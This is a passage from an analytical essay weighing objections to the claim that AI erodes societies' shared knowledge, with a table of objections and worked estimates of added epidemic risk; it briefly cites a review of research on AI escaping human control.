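Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI escaping human control. They found many bold claims with little support, and argue that such imagined futures can't be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. They weren't writing about shared knowledge, but claims of a slow decline are even easier to protect from criticism than claims of a sudden takeover. An election that goes badly seems to confirm the decline, and after one that goes well, someone can still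 say the damage is happening somewhere harder to see. Saifuddin Ahmed's point that election results can't capture a gradual loss of trust is reasonable, but someone could make it after any election.

The best reply is to make the claim testable. Someone who believes the decline has begun could predict how many months longer a dangerous rumour will survive in the next epidemic than a similar one did during Covid-19, or how far doctors' unaided diagnoses will worsen by 2030. If the predictions fail, they should become less confident. Skeptics need to make testable predictions too. Simon and Altay expect society's safeguards, such as people's concern for their reputations, to keep working when anyone can make lifelike fakes, but they don't say what would show they were wrong.

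Bareis and colleagues also want attention to shift from the worst possible consequences of AI to the conditions in which people build and use it today. They cite critics who worry about the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and AI used to police vulnerable groups. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that exaggerated warnings could themselves make people trust accurate news less. According to KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, although there was little sign they had.

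The measures that protect shared knowledge from AI's present harms are mostly the same ones that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Independent statistics offices, a healthy press and outside inspection of AI companies would help whether the worst outcome is a bad law or a million deaths. But when money is short, governments still have to choose between priorities. For example, a government that spends its whole budget for protecting shared knowledge on detecting deepfakes of world leaders has nothing left for the local newspapers that would report a poisoned food supply.

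### What each objection would defeat

The objections most weaken the argument that AI could directly cause a catastrophe by ruining shared knowledge. For that to happen, the damage would have to be severe and hard to repair, and the quick recovery of trust after the midterms is evidence against both.

| Objection | What it would defeat if true | Does the risk-factor argument survive? |
|---|---|---|
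| Few people want or see more falsehood | Most of the harm from mass-produced falsehood, but not from flattery, uniform advice or lost skills | Yes, with a smaller effect |
| The predicted harm didn't appear | Claims that the harm is already large and obvious | Yes |
| AI also improves knowledge | The existence of harm overall | Only if AI still makes people respond worse in emergencies |
| The causes are political | AI's part as the main cause | Yes, but AI's share may be small |
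| Slow decline is hard to refute | Confidence that the harm will reach a catastrophic scale | Yes, where its parts can be tested |

In the earlier epidemic example, damage to shared knowledge raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3.6%. If political causes account for nine-tenths of that increase, AI adds 0.16 percentage points. That increase is small, but for an epidemic that would kill a million people it amounts to 1,600 expected deaths.

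The most serious objection to the risk-factor argument is that AI improves knowledge, because it could then lower the risk instead of raising it. If AI cut the chance of a failed response from 20% to 15%, and the chance of an epidemic stayed at 10%, the risk of an epidemic with a failed response would fall from 2% to 1.5%. The effect may also differ between countries. A chatbot that repeats official case counts will correct rumours where governments report them honestly, but spread a dangerous falsehood where they don't.
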